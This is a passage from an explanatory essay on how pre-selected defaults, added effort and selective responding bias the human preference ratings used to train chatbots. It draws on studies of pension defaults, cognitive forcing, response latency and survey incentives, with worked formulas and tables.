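One model covers most of these explanations. In it, Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, suppose that a person behaves as if choosing anything other than the default costs her an amount γ. If u is the value she places on an option, she switches only when

u(best option) − u(default) > γ

They call γ an "as-if" cost because it describes her behaviour whether or not switching really burdens her. A share π of γ is real, so her net gain from switching is the benefit of the better option minus πγ.

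A rater who likes the plain reply better by 3 units and has an as-if cost of 5 keeps whichever reply is ticked by default. If she liked the plain reply better by 8 units, she would vote for it under both defaults. A rater is frame-consistent when her preference is stronger than her as-if cost. Nobody in this model chooses the unticked reply under both defaults, because a rater who would switch to the plain reply would also keep it if it were already ticked. Monotonicity therefore holds. Frame separability also holds, because the tick does not change how much a rater values either reply.

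The model may also explain why a default could be powerful on a rating screen. An employee lives with her pension choice for decades, while an annotator usually earns the same whichever reply she picks. If the annotator has little at stake, even a small γ may keep her at the default.

### The effort of working out an answer

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports a field experiment in Afghanistan that tested several explanations on the same people. The country's largest mobile phone operator gave 949 employees a savings account funded directly from their salaries. A lottery set the starting contribution at 5% of salary for half of them and at zero for the rest, and set the employer's match at zero, 25% or 50% of what they saved. Employees could change their contribution to any rate between 0 and 10% at any time.

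After two months, 68% of the employees who started at 5% were contributing, compared with 28% of those who started at zero. The default raised participation about as much as a 50% match did. The last two columns below apply the formula for frame-consistent choosers to these results.

| Employer's match | Contributing, default 0% | Contributing, default 5% | Frame-consistent | Of those, prefer to save |
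|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% | 53% | 2% |
| 25% | 27% | 71% | 56% | 48% |
| 50% | 57% | 86% | 71% | 80% |

The default mattered least where the match was highest, which fits the model's prediction that defaults matter less when more is at stake. The top row also allows a rough check on the default-followers, whom the formula leaves out. When the six-month trial ended, the employer stopped all matching and required every employee to decide whether to save. Among those who had started at zero with no match, 34% chose to save. If 34% is the true figure for the whole no-match group, then about 70% of the default-followers wanted to save, compared with 2% of the consistent employees. The comparison is imperfect, since employees had six months to think and some had left by then. Even so, it is a strong reason not to assume that people who follow a default want the same things as people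 who don't.

Physical effort explains little of this result. Employees could change their rate by telling the personnel department in person or by phone, email or text message, and over 70% knew they could do it by phone. Even among the 224 employees who received a reminder text with their current rate and the number to call, only 2.7% switched.

Help with thinking through the decision did lead some employees to switch. The company offered a random half of the employees a financial consultation, and 11.5% of them switched. Of the 54 who did, 47 had asked the adviser to work out how much they would accumulate at different rates. Employees chose whether to ask for this, so those who did may already have been close to switching. Most employees still did not switch after the offer, so the result only partly supports the conclusion of Blumenstock and colleagues that mental effort and procrastination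 cause much of the default effect.

Reading two long replies and choosing between them also takes mental effort. A rater who skips this and keeps the default satisfies monotonicity, and the formula still works for the consistent raters. But she may not yet have a considered preference for the developer to discover, unlike a rater who knows which reply she prefers but finds the extra click tiresome.

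### Putting it off

Procrastination requires a cost now and a benefit later. In the model that Blumenstock and colleagues use, switching brings a delayed benefit v and an immediate cost c, and β is the present-bias factor from the payment example, applied here to everything in the future. Her view today is

value of switching today = βv − c

value of switching next month = βv − βc

With β = 0.7, v = 10 and c = 8, switching today is worth −1 and switching next month is worth 1.4, so she decides to switch next month. When next month comes, she makes the same calculation and postpones again. If she never learns to expect this, she stays at the default indefinitely, even though switching would leave her better off in the long run.

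The researchers measured present bias (β) with choices between real payments at different dates. Employees near the patient end of the sample were 9 percentage points less likely to have stayed at their default than those near the impatient end. This supports procrastination as one cause, though β alone accounted for only about 1% of the variation in who stayed. The company also offered some employees an immediate consultation and others one a week later. 73% accepted the immediate consultation and 79% the delayed one, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was wider among present-biased employees, but it lost statistical significance once the researchers added a full set of controls.

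Raters have little room to procrastinate when they must answer before the next pair appears. Procrastination matters more where feedback is optional, or where a rater can keep the preselected answer for now and plan to review it later. As before, the estimate for consistent raters remains valid if present bias only delays the switch away from the default.

### Defaults that change what people want

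When the no-match employees finally had to decide, 50% of those who had started at 5% chose to continue, compared with 34% of those who had started at zero. Both groups faced the same decision, so a reluctance to switch cannot explain the gap. Starting at 5% had also changed how people saw their finances. Across all levels of matching, it raised from 64% to 71% the share who said they were not too financially constrained to save.

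Frame separability may therefore have held when employees first saw their default but failed as they gained experience of saving. Participation fell steeply when the matching money stopped, but Blumenstock and colleagues still found larger balances two years later among employees randomly assigned to start at 5%.

Pre-selecting the flattering reply once is unlikely to change a rater's taste, but pre-selecting it in every pair for months might, if she came to regard it as the normal way for a chatbot to talk. Choosing the default by coin flip for each pair guards against that, because neither kind of reply becomes the usual default.

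### Never noticing the choice

Drug insurance for low-income elderly people in the United States is an extreme case of people keeping a default. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* uses natural experiments in which people's default plans changed from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to their choices, and estimates that 96% followed the new default. It attributes two-thirds of the variation in active choice to temporary changes in the same person's attention, so it treats the little active choosing that occurred as largely random.

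If attention is random, meaning that whether a rater notices the tick is unrelated to which reply she prefers, then the raters who notice it are a fair sample of everyone, and their preferences represent those of the rest. "Consistent" then describes a rater's state at a particular moment more than a lasting trait. The same rater may read carefully at ten in the morning and keep every tick at five in the afternoon.

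However, very few informative votes remain. Suppose only 4% of raters are consistent and they split evenly between the replies. With 1,000 raters per default, the estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when 75% are consistent.

Raters may also pay more attention when more is at stake. If they look closely only when one reply seems much worse to them, the consistent group overrepresents people with strong views. The switching-cost model then applies again, with γ as the effort of paying attention.

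### Thinking of the default's merits first

A default can also serve as a reference point, so that giving it up feels like a loss. Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, studied this by asking members of an online panel to imagine that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted either cheap, inefficient light bulbs or expensive, efficient ones. The contractor offered to swap them for the other kind at no charge. Before choosing, participants wrote their thoughts and marked each as for or against a particular bulb.

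Of the 190 people whose answers the team analysed, 43.8% chose the inefficient bulb when it was already installed and 20.2% when the other one was. The default also changed their thoughts. People listed more points in favour of the installed bulb, and listed them earlier. The team measured order as

Order = 2 × (median rank of thoughts against the default − median rank of thoughts for it) / number of thoughts

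A person with two thoughts for the installed bulb followed by two against it has median ranks of 1.5 and 3.5, which give an order score of 1, the maximum. The reverse sequence gives −1. Of the people whose early thoughts favoured the efficient bulb, 9.3% chose the inefficient one, compared with 59.5% of the rest. Once the team accounted for the order or the balance of thoughts, the default had no statistically significant direct effect. Ratings of how easy the choice was, or of how much the contractor seemed to want a particular answer, did not predict who kept the default.

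These correlations don't establish cause, because someone who already wants a bulb will naturally think of its advantages first. Dinner and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they controlled which thoughts people listed first, and found that this could reduce the default effect. People may also be poor judges of whether they chose something because it was easy.

A default may change what a rater thinks of first, such as the flattering reply's warmth if that reply is already ticked, or the rent if the plain reply is. She may then sincerely prefer whichever reply is ticked, in which case frame separability fails for her. The estimate for consistent raters can still describe people who choose the same reply under either default. But with such raters in the population, the range of 40% to 65% for everyone no longer bounds a single true figure, because some raters have no preference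 independent of the default. A developer would have to decide whether to count preferences that depend on what a rater thinks of first.

### Reading the tick as a hint

People may also keep a default because they think whoever set it knows better. For *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They concluded that default effects arise partly because a policymaker's choice of default can reveal their attitude. The installed light bulb and the Afghan experiment show that there are other mechanisms too. The Afghan employees knew that a lottery had set their starting rate, yet the default still raised participation by 40 percentage points.

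How far people trust a default depends on who set it. *Communicating through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025) reports laboratory experiments in which people's willingness to accept a default depended on whether the person setting it shared their interests and on how good each side's information was. People also followed defaults more often than equally informative advice, so a default seems to influence them beyond the information it conveys.

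On a rating screen, annotators are likely to take a pre-selected answer as a hint about the correct one. The company has usually seen far more ratings than any one annotator has, and it may check their work against reference answers, so they have good reason to suspect that the pre-selected answer is the one the company expects. Some labelling tools pre-select a model's own suggestion, and there the suspicion is justified. The default then carries real information about quality, which also breaks frame exogeneity.

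If two replies disagree about a drug dose, a pharmacist will pick the right one wherever the tick is, while a rater who knows nothing about the drug may sensibly follow the tick. Only the pharmacist counts as consistent, so in this case the formula selects the better-informed person. The café replies take less knowledge to judge, and a rater who defers to the tick may be abandoning a good opinion of her own. Monotonicity also fails if some raters choose against the tick because they distrust the company.

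A developer could announce that chance decides the default, as the Afghan employer did. This should weaken the hint, though not everyone will believe the announcement. At the end of the trial, 75% of the employees said they believed the lottery for matching money was random, and 14% said they did not.

Some raters anchor, meaning that they shift their answer partway toward the default. For example, a rater who would have said 5 on a five-point scale might say 4 after being told that a typical answer is 2. The switching-cost model doesn't cover this, because it assumes that anyone who leaves the default chooses their favourite option. On a scale, we can tell the two apart by looking at answers next to the default. Under the switching-cost model, these answers lose votes because people who slightly prefer them don't bother to move, whereas anchoring gives them more votes. Goldin and Reck report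 that data on pensions, charitable gifts, taxi tips and office thermostats fit the switching-cost pattern.

Ordinary people also treat a kept default as weak evidence of what someone wants. *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, by Liu, McKenzie and Schachner, starts from the finding that people infer a stronger preference when someone switches away from a default than when someone accepts it. The paper tests whether this inference is sound causal reasoning, in which the default is an alternative explanation for the choice. The formula for consistent raters relies on the same asymmetry.

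### When a rater's beliefs about the AI change

A hint changes what a rater believes about the answers in front of her. She may also hold beliefs about what the AI can do, and Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, show that these can change her ratings too. Their argument starts with a risky move that leads to a junction. If the agent handles the junction well it gains 10, and if it blunders it loses 10. A safe move gives 0. When a rater believes that the agent blunders with probability p, the risky move is worth

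10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p

Two raters who want the same outcome should prefer different moves if one expects blunders 20% of the time and the other expects them 70% of the time. The risky move is worth 6 to the first rater and −4 to the second, so only the first should prefer it to the safe move.

To test whether people rate this way, the team showed participants 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. One clip in each pair showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car carried it out badly, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people, and the team analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence.

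Participants who watched the crashes leaned further toward the cautious clips than those who watched good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The experiment shows that beliefs can change ratings of AI behaviour. But neither group differed significantly from people who watched no video, so the experiment does not establish how far either video moved people from their usual answers.

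The videos are not frames, because they change what raters have reason to prefer. A developer who treated them as frames would discard the raters who responded sensibly to evidence about the car. The same problem arises when raters know that a tick came from a strong model, or when a label shows which company's chatbot wrote each reply.

Training usually goes better when raters have accurate beliefs about the agent, but not always. Dandekar and colleagues trained a simulated agent on a small grid with cliffs, using artificial ratings instead of human ones. When the agent's error setting was high, at 0.5, ratings based on that setting led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for ratings that assumed no errors. When the setting was 0.1, the ratings that assumed no errors did better, at 3.11 compared with 1.47.

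### Whether the cost of switching counts

Even a developer who knew why each rater kept the default tick would have to make a value judgment about whether the default effect is a mistake or reflects a cost that matters to the rater. Uncertainty over this is called normative ambiguity. In Goldin and Reck's model, it is uncertainty about π, the share of the as-if cost that is real. Different explanations for default effects imply very different values of π.

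| Why the person keeps the default | π |
|---|---|
| She weighs the effort of switching correctly | 1 |
| She overestimates the effort | Between 0 and 1 |
| She is present-biased and knows it | β |
| She procrastinates forever without realising it | 0 |
| She never notices that there is a choice | 0 |
| She is reluctant to give up what feels like hers | Disputed, from 0 to 1 |

The rater who prefers the plain reply by 3 units has an as-if cost of 5, so making her choose changes her well-being by 3 − 5π. She gains if π is below 0.6 and loses if it is above. Either way, she keeps the tick whenever she can.

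Goldin and Reck prove that this problem is general. If a policymaker can require everyone to choose, doing so is the best policy when π is low enough for everyone, because people get what they want with little real burden. When π is high enough, requiring a choice is worse than any other default. People who would have kept the default because switching wasn't worth the burden now have to bear it anyway.

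They use data from an American firm that matched half of what employees saved, up to 6% of salary, to show how much depends on π. To explain how many people stayed at the default, an employee earning $40,000 would have to act as if switching cost $2,028 on average. If the firm can only choose a default rate between 0 and 15%, then 6% is best for any π. This agrees with Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), who found that the best default for pension plans hardly changed across several psychological explanations. But if the firm can also require an active decision, doing so is better when π is below 0.08, which means the real cost of switching is under about $162. Above that, the 6% default is better.

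At this employee's hourly wage, $162 is more than eight hours of work. Goldin and Reck lean toward requiring a decision because they think few people need that long to choose a pension rate. They also show that this is riskier than keeping the default. Compared with an ideal in which everyone gets their favourite rate at no cost, the 6% default loses between 0.4% and 0.5% of salary for any π. Requiring a decision loses nothing if π is 0 and 4.4% of salary if π is 1. A firm that considered every value of π equally likely would expect to lose 2.3% by requiring decisions and 0.4% by keeping the default.

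Research on mechanisms can narrow the range without settling the matter. Goldin and Reck cite two studies of health insurance in which as-if switching costs fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds once the researchers allowed for inattention. Somebody still has to judge whether the effort of attention should count as a burden. *The Double Dividend of Nudges* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2024) provides evidence that it sometimes should. Laboratory participants did two tasks at once, and a good default on one improved their choices on the other as well, because it freed mental effort. An annotator who keeps a default tick on an easy pair may likewise have more attention left for a hard one.

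The case for requiring a decision also assumes that people choose well once they have to. In Goldin and Reck's model, if employees tend to save about 7% less than they should, that is enough to remove the advantage of active choice, even when π is 0. Many rating screens already require a choice because they have no pre-selected answer, but a rater can still click on the first compliment she sees, or at random.

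Normative ambiguity affects the reward a developer estimates as well as the rater's well-being. Take the stronger default from earlier, where the flattering reply gets 40% of votes without the tick and 90% with it, so half of all raters keep whichever reply is ticked. If they keep it because they are nearly indifferent and changing it isn't worth a click, the developer could count each of them as half a vote for each reply. Flattery then has 65% support and a reward advantage of 0.62. If they keep it because their attention lapsed at random, their answers are missing, and the consistent raters can stand in for them. Flattery then has 80% support and an advantage of 1.39, more than twice as large, although the votes are the same in both cases.

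## Changing the effort of answering

In the running example, 25 of every 100 raters keep whichever reply is already ticked. If switching took less effort, some of them would switch, and their votes would show which reply they prefer. But the effect of adding or removing effort depends on where the designer does it.

| What takes effort | Example on the café screen | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the default | Raters have to open a menu to move the tick | More raters keep the default |
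| Thinking before answering | Raters have to write down a reason before they vote | Some raters choose a different reply |
| Giving any feedback at all | Users have to type a comment before their thumbs-up counts | Fewer people answer, and the mix of people changes |

One design can have several of these effects at once. Requiring a comment makes some users think and others leave without answering. If approval falls after a developer starts requiring comments, people may have changed their minds, or different people may be answering.

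### Making a default easier to leave

Goldin and Reck propose randomising how easily people follow the default, as well as the default itself. They call this second randomisation a decision quality instrument. It changes how many people the default sways without changing what they prefer. Suppose the café raters have had to open a menu to move the tick. A second coin flip now assigns half of them to a screen where a single click moves it. Let Z = 0 for raters with the menu and Z = 1 for raters with the single click. As before, D = 1 if the flattering reply starts with the tick and D = 0 if the plain one does. Each rater sees one of the four resulting versions of the screen.

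The votes below are again Goldin and Reck's hypothetical figures.

| | Vote for flattery, plain ticked | Vote for flattery, flattering ticked | Frame-consistent | Of those, prefer flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu (Z = 0) | 40% | 65% | 75% | 53% |
| Single click (Z = 1) | 45% | 50% | 95% | 47% |

When the plain reply starts with the tick, the easier switch raises the vote for flattery from 40% to 45%. So 5 more raters in every 100 move the tick to the flattering reply. When the flattering reply starts with the tick, its vote falls from 65% to 50%, so 15 more in every 100 move the tick to the plain reply. Altogether 20 in every 100 raters have become frame-consistent, and 5 of those 20 prefer flattery. Writing Ȳ(D, Z) for the flattering reply's vote share on each version of the screen, the calculation is

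share of newly consistent raters who prefer flattery

= [Ȳ(0,1) − Ȳ(0,0)] / { [Ȳ(1,0) − Ȳ(0,0)] − [Ȳ(1,1) − Ȳ(0,1)] }

= 0.05 / (0.25 − 0.05) = 25%

The denominator is the amount by which the easier switch shrinks the effect of the default.

With the menu, the developer could tell only that between 40% and 65% of all raters preferred flattery. With the single click, only 5 in every 100 raters still follow the default, and the range narrows to between 45% and 50%, so at most half of all raters prefer the flattering reply. A small majority of the originally consistent raters did prefer it, so a developer who assumed that default-followers want the same things as everyone else would have rewarded flattery.

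The switching-cost model is one explanation for the difference. The rater who prefers the plain reply by 3 units abandons a flattering default once her as-if cost drops from 5 to 2. Under this model, the newly consistent raters are those whose preferences were too weak to make them use the menu but strong enough to make them click. In this example, most of them mildly prefer the plain reply. If the developer tried several levels of effort, applying the formula to each pair of levels would show how preferences vary with sensitivity to the default. With only two levels, any estimate for the last 5 raters depends on an assumption about how strength of preference is distributed.

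Effort is only one possible instrument. Goldin and Reck also suggest asking some people to memorise a ten-digit number before they choose, or making one option stand out more. For pensions, they suggest giving a random group of employees a simpler way to choose a plan.

### The assumptions, and a parallel with job training

The earlier assumptions about separability, consistency and monotonicity have to hold at both levels of effort. The instrument adds three requirements:

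1. Both coin flips must be unrelated to how raters would vote on any of the four screens.
2. The easier switch must make some raters consistent and must not make anyone inconsistent. In symbols, C_i(1) ≥ C_i(0) for every rater, where C_i(Z) is 1 if rater i is frame-consistent at that level of effort.
3. The reply a rater prefers, Y*_i, must not depend on Z. This is the exclusion restriction.

Economists use the same reasoning to evaluate programmes such as job training. Suppose a lottery offers some unemployed people a place on a course. Some people would attend with or without the offer, some would never attend, and some would attend only if they received the offer. If the offer discourages nobody from attending and affects earnings only through attendance, an economist can divide its effect on average earnings by its effect on the attendance rate. The result is the course's average effect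 on the earnings of people who attend only because of the offer, called a local average treatment effect.

Making it easier to switch corresponds to offering the job training course, and being frame-consistent corresponds to attending it. In the example, 75% of raters are consistent on both screens, 20% only on the easy one and 5% on neither. The 25% figure is "local" because it describes only the 20%, and a different change in effort would pick out different people. Course attendance is recorded, but nobody can observe which raters are consistent, so the method needs frame monotonicity on top of the usual assumptions.

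The 25% estimate also needs many votes. With 1,000 raters on each of the four screens, its standard error is about 9 percentage points by the usual approximation, compared with 1.4 points for the simpler estimate of 53%.

### When the effort changes the votes themselves

The exclusion restriction is easy to break by accident. Suppose the single-click screen also shows the two replies side by side, while the old menu hid one of them. Some raters who chose flattery under either default now notice the remark about the café's costs and choose the plain reply under either default. If 3 raters in every 100 do this, the votes on the easy screen become 42% and 47%. The formula then gives 0.02 / 0.20, or 10%, instead of 25%, and nothing in the four vote shares looks wrong. Because the formula divides by 0.20, each percentage point by which the screen directly changes the votes moves the estimate by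 five points.

Goldin and Reck point out that a developer can test for this where there is no framing effect. On the rating screen, the developer can show the same pair to other raters with neither reply ticked and randomise the effort of voting for either one. These raters have no default to follow, so the extra effort should not change the vote shares. If it does, effort affects votes in some way besides changing who follows the default. The left and right positions should also be random, since hurried raters may click whichever reply is on the left.

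Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. With 1,000 raters at each level of effort, the test could easily miss a shift of four percentage points, which would move the estimate by 20 points. It would also miss changes of mind in opposite directions, because they would cancel out.

The formula fails if a rater changes her vote because she has thought harder, whichever way we explain the change. If she now wants something different, the exclusion restriction has failed. If she always wanted plain advice but used to pick flattery in haste, the consistency principle had already failed on the harder screen. An instrument for studying defaults should therefore be mechanical, such as adding or removing a click. A developer who wants to make people think needs to compare raters who do the thinking step with similar raters who don't.

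### Making people think first

Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, describe several reasons for making a product harder to use, including that friction can help people resist an impulse they would regret and can interrupt behaviour that has become automatic. The paper presents a conceptual model and does not test whether friction has either effect. The experiments that test friction mostly involve people using or checking AI output, and they did not collect preferences for training a model.

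*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an early and influential experiment in which 199 online workers saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested an answer with an explanation, but a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer on their own before seeing it, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three designs, called cognitive forcing functions, were meant to make participants think.

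| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |

Forcing made people less likely to accept bad advice, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no advice. The AI was wrong on one question in four, so a gain of 19 percentage points on those questions should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that participants also rejected some good advice. The added friction seems to have made them defer less to the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad.

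The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether thinking or waiting caused the effect. Participants in the 30-second condition could see the meal the whole time. They may have worked out an answer while they waited, as the researchers expected, or the pause may have affected them in some other way.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who did better on questions where the advice was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. The gains were also larger among people who enjoy effortful thinking. In that group, the share who got the complete answer right despite bad advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. If a thinking step on a rating screen works the same way, the votes that change will come mostly from people who like to think, and they may want different things from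 a chatbot than other people do.

### A control group that only waits

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate thinking from waiting. They asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week and then judge eight AI-written passages on the same subject, half of which contained an error. One group wrote without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot throughout. A third group used a design called Engage-to-Unlock, in which the chatbot only coached them until their own draft contained a position and an argument for it, after which it would write text for them. The fourth group had the same coaching chatbot, but each person's was set to unlock at the time one had unlocked for someone in the third group, regardless of what the person had written.

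| | Ordinary chatbot | Time-matched unlock | Engage-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Errors both spotted and correctly classified | 38% | 45% | 44% |
| Correctly classified, once spotted | 78% | 84% | 90% |

Having to think first did not make people significantly better at telling sound passages from flawed ones. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. People in the Engage-to-Unlock group classified the errors they had spotted more accurately than ordinary chatbot users, but the groups spotted different errors, so that comparison is hard to interpret. The clearest difference was in speed. The Engage-to-Unlock group judged the passages about three minutes faster than the time-matched group and almost five minutes faster than ordinary chatbot users, without losing accuracy.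 They also reported more effort than ordinary chatbot users, although the two tasks together took no longer.

The time-matched comparison gives some evidence that thinking had an effect beyond that of waiting, but the control group had problems. Su and colleagues recruited it later, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. Of its 94 members, 34 submitted their essays without the chatbot ever unlocking, 14 of them because a timer stopped working after 20 minutes. Of the other 60, 22 had already written a position and an argument when the chatbot unlocked, so they had done the same thinking as the Engage-to-Unlock group.

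A version for the café replies would be simpler. A random third of raters would write a sentence about the strengths of each reply before voting. Each person in another third would see the replies for as long as one of the writers had, then vote. The rest would vote whenever they liked. If the writers voted differently from the people who waited, the writing would explain the difference. If both groups voted differently from the people who could vote at once, extra time with the replies would be enough to explain that difference.

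Some annotation projects already ask for reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human preferences between AI replies, includes written justifications, which its guidelines limited to one or two sentences. They average 215 characters, compared with 483 in an earlier dataset from the same series that had no such limit. The justifications alone can't show whether writing them changed any votes, because an annotator could pick the flattering reply on impulse and then find a respectable reason for it. To find out, the project would have to let a random group of annotators vote without writing anything.

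### When waiting or effort changes the rating

A pause can also change ratings when it comes before the rater has a reply to think about. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do three writing or advice tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it began each reply, and the same model wrote the replies in every condition.

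People rated the chatbot's replies as more thoughtful after the longer waits, with average scores out of seven of 5.76 at 2 seconds, 6.09 at 9 seconds and 6.11 at 20 seconds. They also rated replies as more useful at 9 seconds (6.44) than at 2 (6.19). Ratings of clarity and trustworthiness did not change significantly, nor did the number of prompts people sent. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only 5 described using the time themselves, for example to plan their next question.

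So the delay mostly changed the raters' beliefs about the chatbot, not how carefully they considered its replies. This matches Lambert's worry that users think less of a reasoning model that answers quickly. The differences are small, about a third of a point, but they would matter if a developer compared a slow model with a fast one. They also show that a pause can break the exclusion restriction. If raters have to wait before voting, the developer should start the wait after both replies have appeared and tell raters plainly that the website is imposing it.

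Physical effort may have a similar side effect. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, asked 29 people to write prompts for AI-generated stories. To submit a prompt of fewer than 150 words, they had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times, with shorter prompts requiring more effort. Both methods led to longer prompts and made people feel more strongly that the story was theirs, but people found them more demanding and frustrating than an ordinary button. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice or tiredness may account for part of the difference.

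The participants wrote prompts rather than rated replies. But if effort also makes raters more attached to their answers, a rater who has typed three sentences defending a flattering reply may be less willing to reconsider. The friction would then reinforce the impulsive answer it was meant to correct.

### Who bothers to answer

Paid annotators usually have to answer every question, but ordinary users can ignore the thumbs altogether. Effort then changes who gives feedback.

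Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of users rate a reply when it takes one click, and that 70% of them approve. A random half of the users must instead type a reason before their rating counts, and only 4% of them do. Assume that everyone who would type a reason would also have clicked. Out of every 1,000 users, 100 would click, 70 to approve and 30 to disapprove, and 40 of those 100 would also type a reason if required. From the one-click data alone, the approval rate among those 40 could be anywhere from 25%, if they include all 30 who disapprove and only 10 who approve, to 100%, if they all approve.

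Now suppose that 50% of the people who type a reason approve. This could happen without anyone changing their mind, if 20 approvers and 20 disapprovers typed a reason while 50 approvers and 10 disapprovers gave up. The developer therefore can't conclude from this result that writing a reason made people more critical. Under the assumption above, and leaving aside chance, only an approval rate below 25% would prove that some people had changed their answers.

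A better design would record the click first and ask for a reason afterwards. The developer would then know how both the 40 and the people who dropped out had first voted, and could see whether any of the 40 changed their answer. The drawback is that the later rating would no longer be fresh, because people would already have committed to an answer.

The same problem can bias an experiment on defaults. If the menu makes some users leave without voting, the people who remain on the hard screen are no longer comparable with those on the easy one, even though the screens were assigned at random.

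Nie and colleagues saw the effects of uneven feedback in Meta's AI characters. Users often gave no thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question, and reacted to the final answer instead. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured wordy answers over useful questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The balance of positive and negative clicks differed so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict clicks from the activity alone, regardless of the reply's quality.

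More clicks of the same kind would not solve this. Let q be the share of users who are satisfied, r₊ the chance that a satisfied user clicks thumbs-up, and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs-down. In the example, the developer observes only two products:

q × r₊ = 7% and (1 − q) × r₋ = 3%

All three rows below fit those figures exactly.

| Satisfied users (q) | Satisfied users who click (r₊) | Dissatisfied users who click (r₋) |
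|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 6% |
| 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 30% |

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) deals with this ambiguity by adding outside information. Its statistical model starts with a rough estimate of how often users give a thumbs-up and how much more often they give a thumbs-down. In tests on a public dataset, it estimated the true overall quality to within 4 to 13 percentage points. However, the tests simulated which ratings went missing, so they can't show how accurate the method would be with real users who differ from its assumptions.

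### Offering a random group a reason to respond

A developer can get some of the missing information by randomising an incentive to give feedback. Suppose a random group of users is offered a small reward for rating a reply, whichever way they vote. Continuing the invented example, 14% of them rate and 60% of those approve. That makes 8.4% of all users in this group who approve, compared with 7% in the group without a reward. If the reward puts nobody off and changes nobody's opinion, the extra raters have an approval rate of

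(8.4% − 7%) / (14% − 10%) = 35%

This is half the rate among people who rate without a reward. The formula has the same structure as the one for newly consistent raters but is easier to apply because the developer can see who gave a rating.

Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, used this method in a Norwegian survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults and randomly varied their chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. The chance was zero, low (1% or 5%) or higher (7% or 10%). The agency also had official records of everyone's earnings and employment, including those of people who never answered, so the researchers could check their corrections against these records.

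Participation rose from 45.7% without an incentive to 51.6% with the higher incentive, but the results became less representative. Before the lockdown, participants without an incentive earned 18% more than the general population, while those with the higher incentive earned 30% more. Similarly, a developer who doubles the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by making them easier to click may get a less accurate picture of what users think.

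The answers alone revealed the problem. Because incentives were assigned at random, every incentive group should have given similar answers on average if participation had been unrelated to people's circumstances. But 7.5% of participants without an incentive had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those with the higher one. By the formula for extra participants, about 32% of the people who answered only because of the incentive had been furloughed or lost their jobs, compared with 3% of those who answered without one. The two groups did not differ significantly in age, sex, schooling or immigrant status, so adjusting for these traits could not have removed the bias, and sometimes it made the bias worse.

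The method has two limits that would be more serious for chatbots. First, the estimates are noisy when an incentive persuades few people to respond. Dutz and colleagues estimated, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, that an impossible 102% of the extra participants had been employed before the lockdown. Thumbs ratings attract far fewer responses than an official survey. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), which surveyed researchers by email, incentives and two reminders together raised participation from 1.9% to about 4.5%, so they persuaded fewer than 3 people in every 100.

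Second, an incentive gives no direct information about the people who still don't answer. Without further assumptions, Dutz and colleagues could conclude only that between 34% and 83% of Norwegians had been employed before the lockdown, when the true figure was 57%. If 86% of chatbot users stay silent even with a reward, approval could similarly be anywhere from 8% to 94%. Narrowing that range requires assumptions about how silent users compare with those who answer.

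Those assumptions can fail when people stay silent for different reasons. In Norway, incentives and reminders changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. Dutz and colleagues concluded that some people had seen the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time, while others had never noticed it. Their estimates came closer to the official records once they modelled these two groups separately. Chatbot users may differ in the same way, with some ignoring the thumbs and others never noticing them. A developer could learn about both groups by separately randomising a reward and a more visible button. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) proposes a correction based on repeated requests to the same people, which a company could use if it can't randomise rewards.

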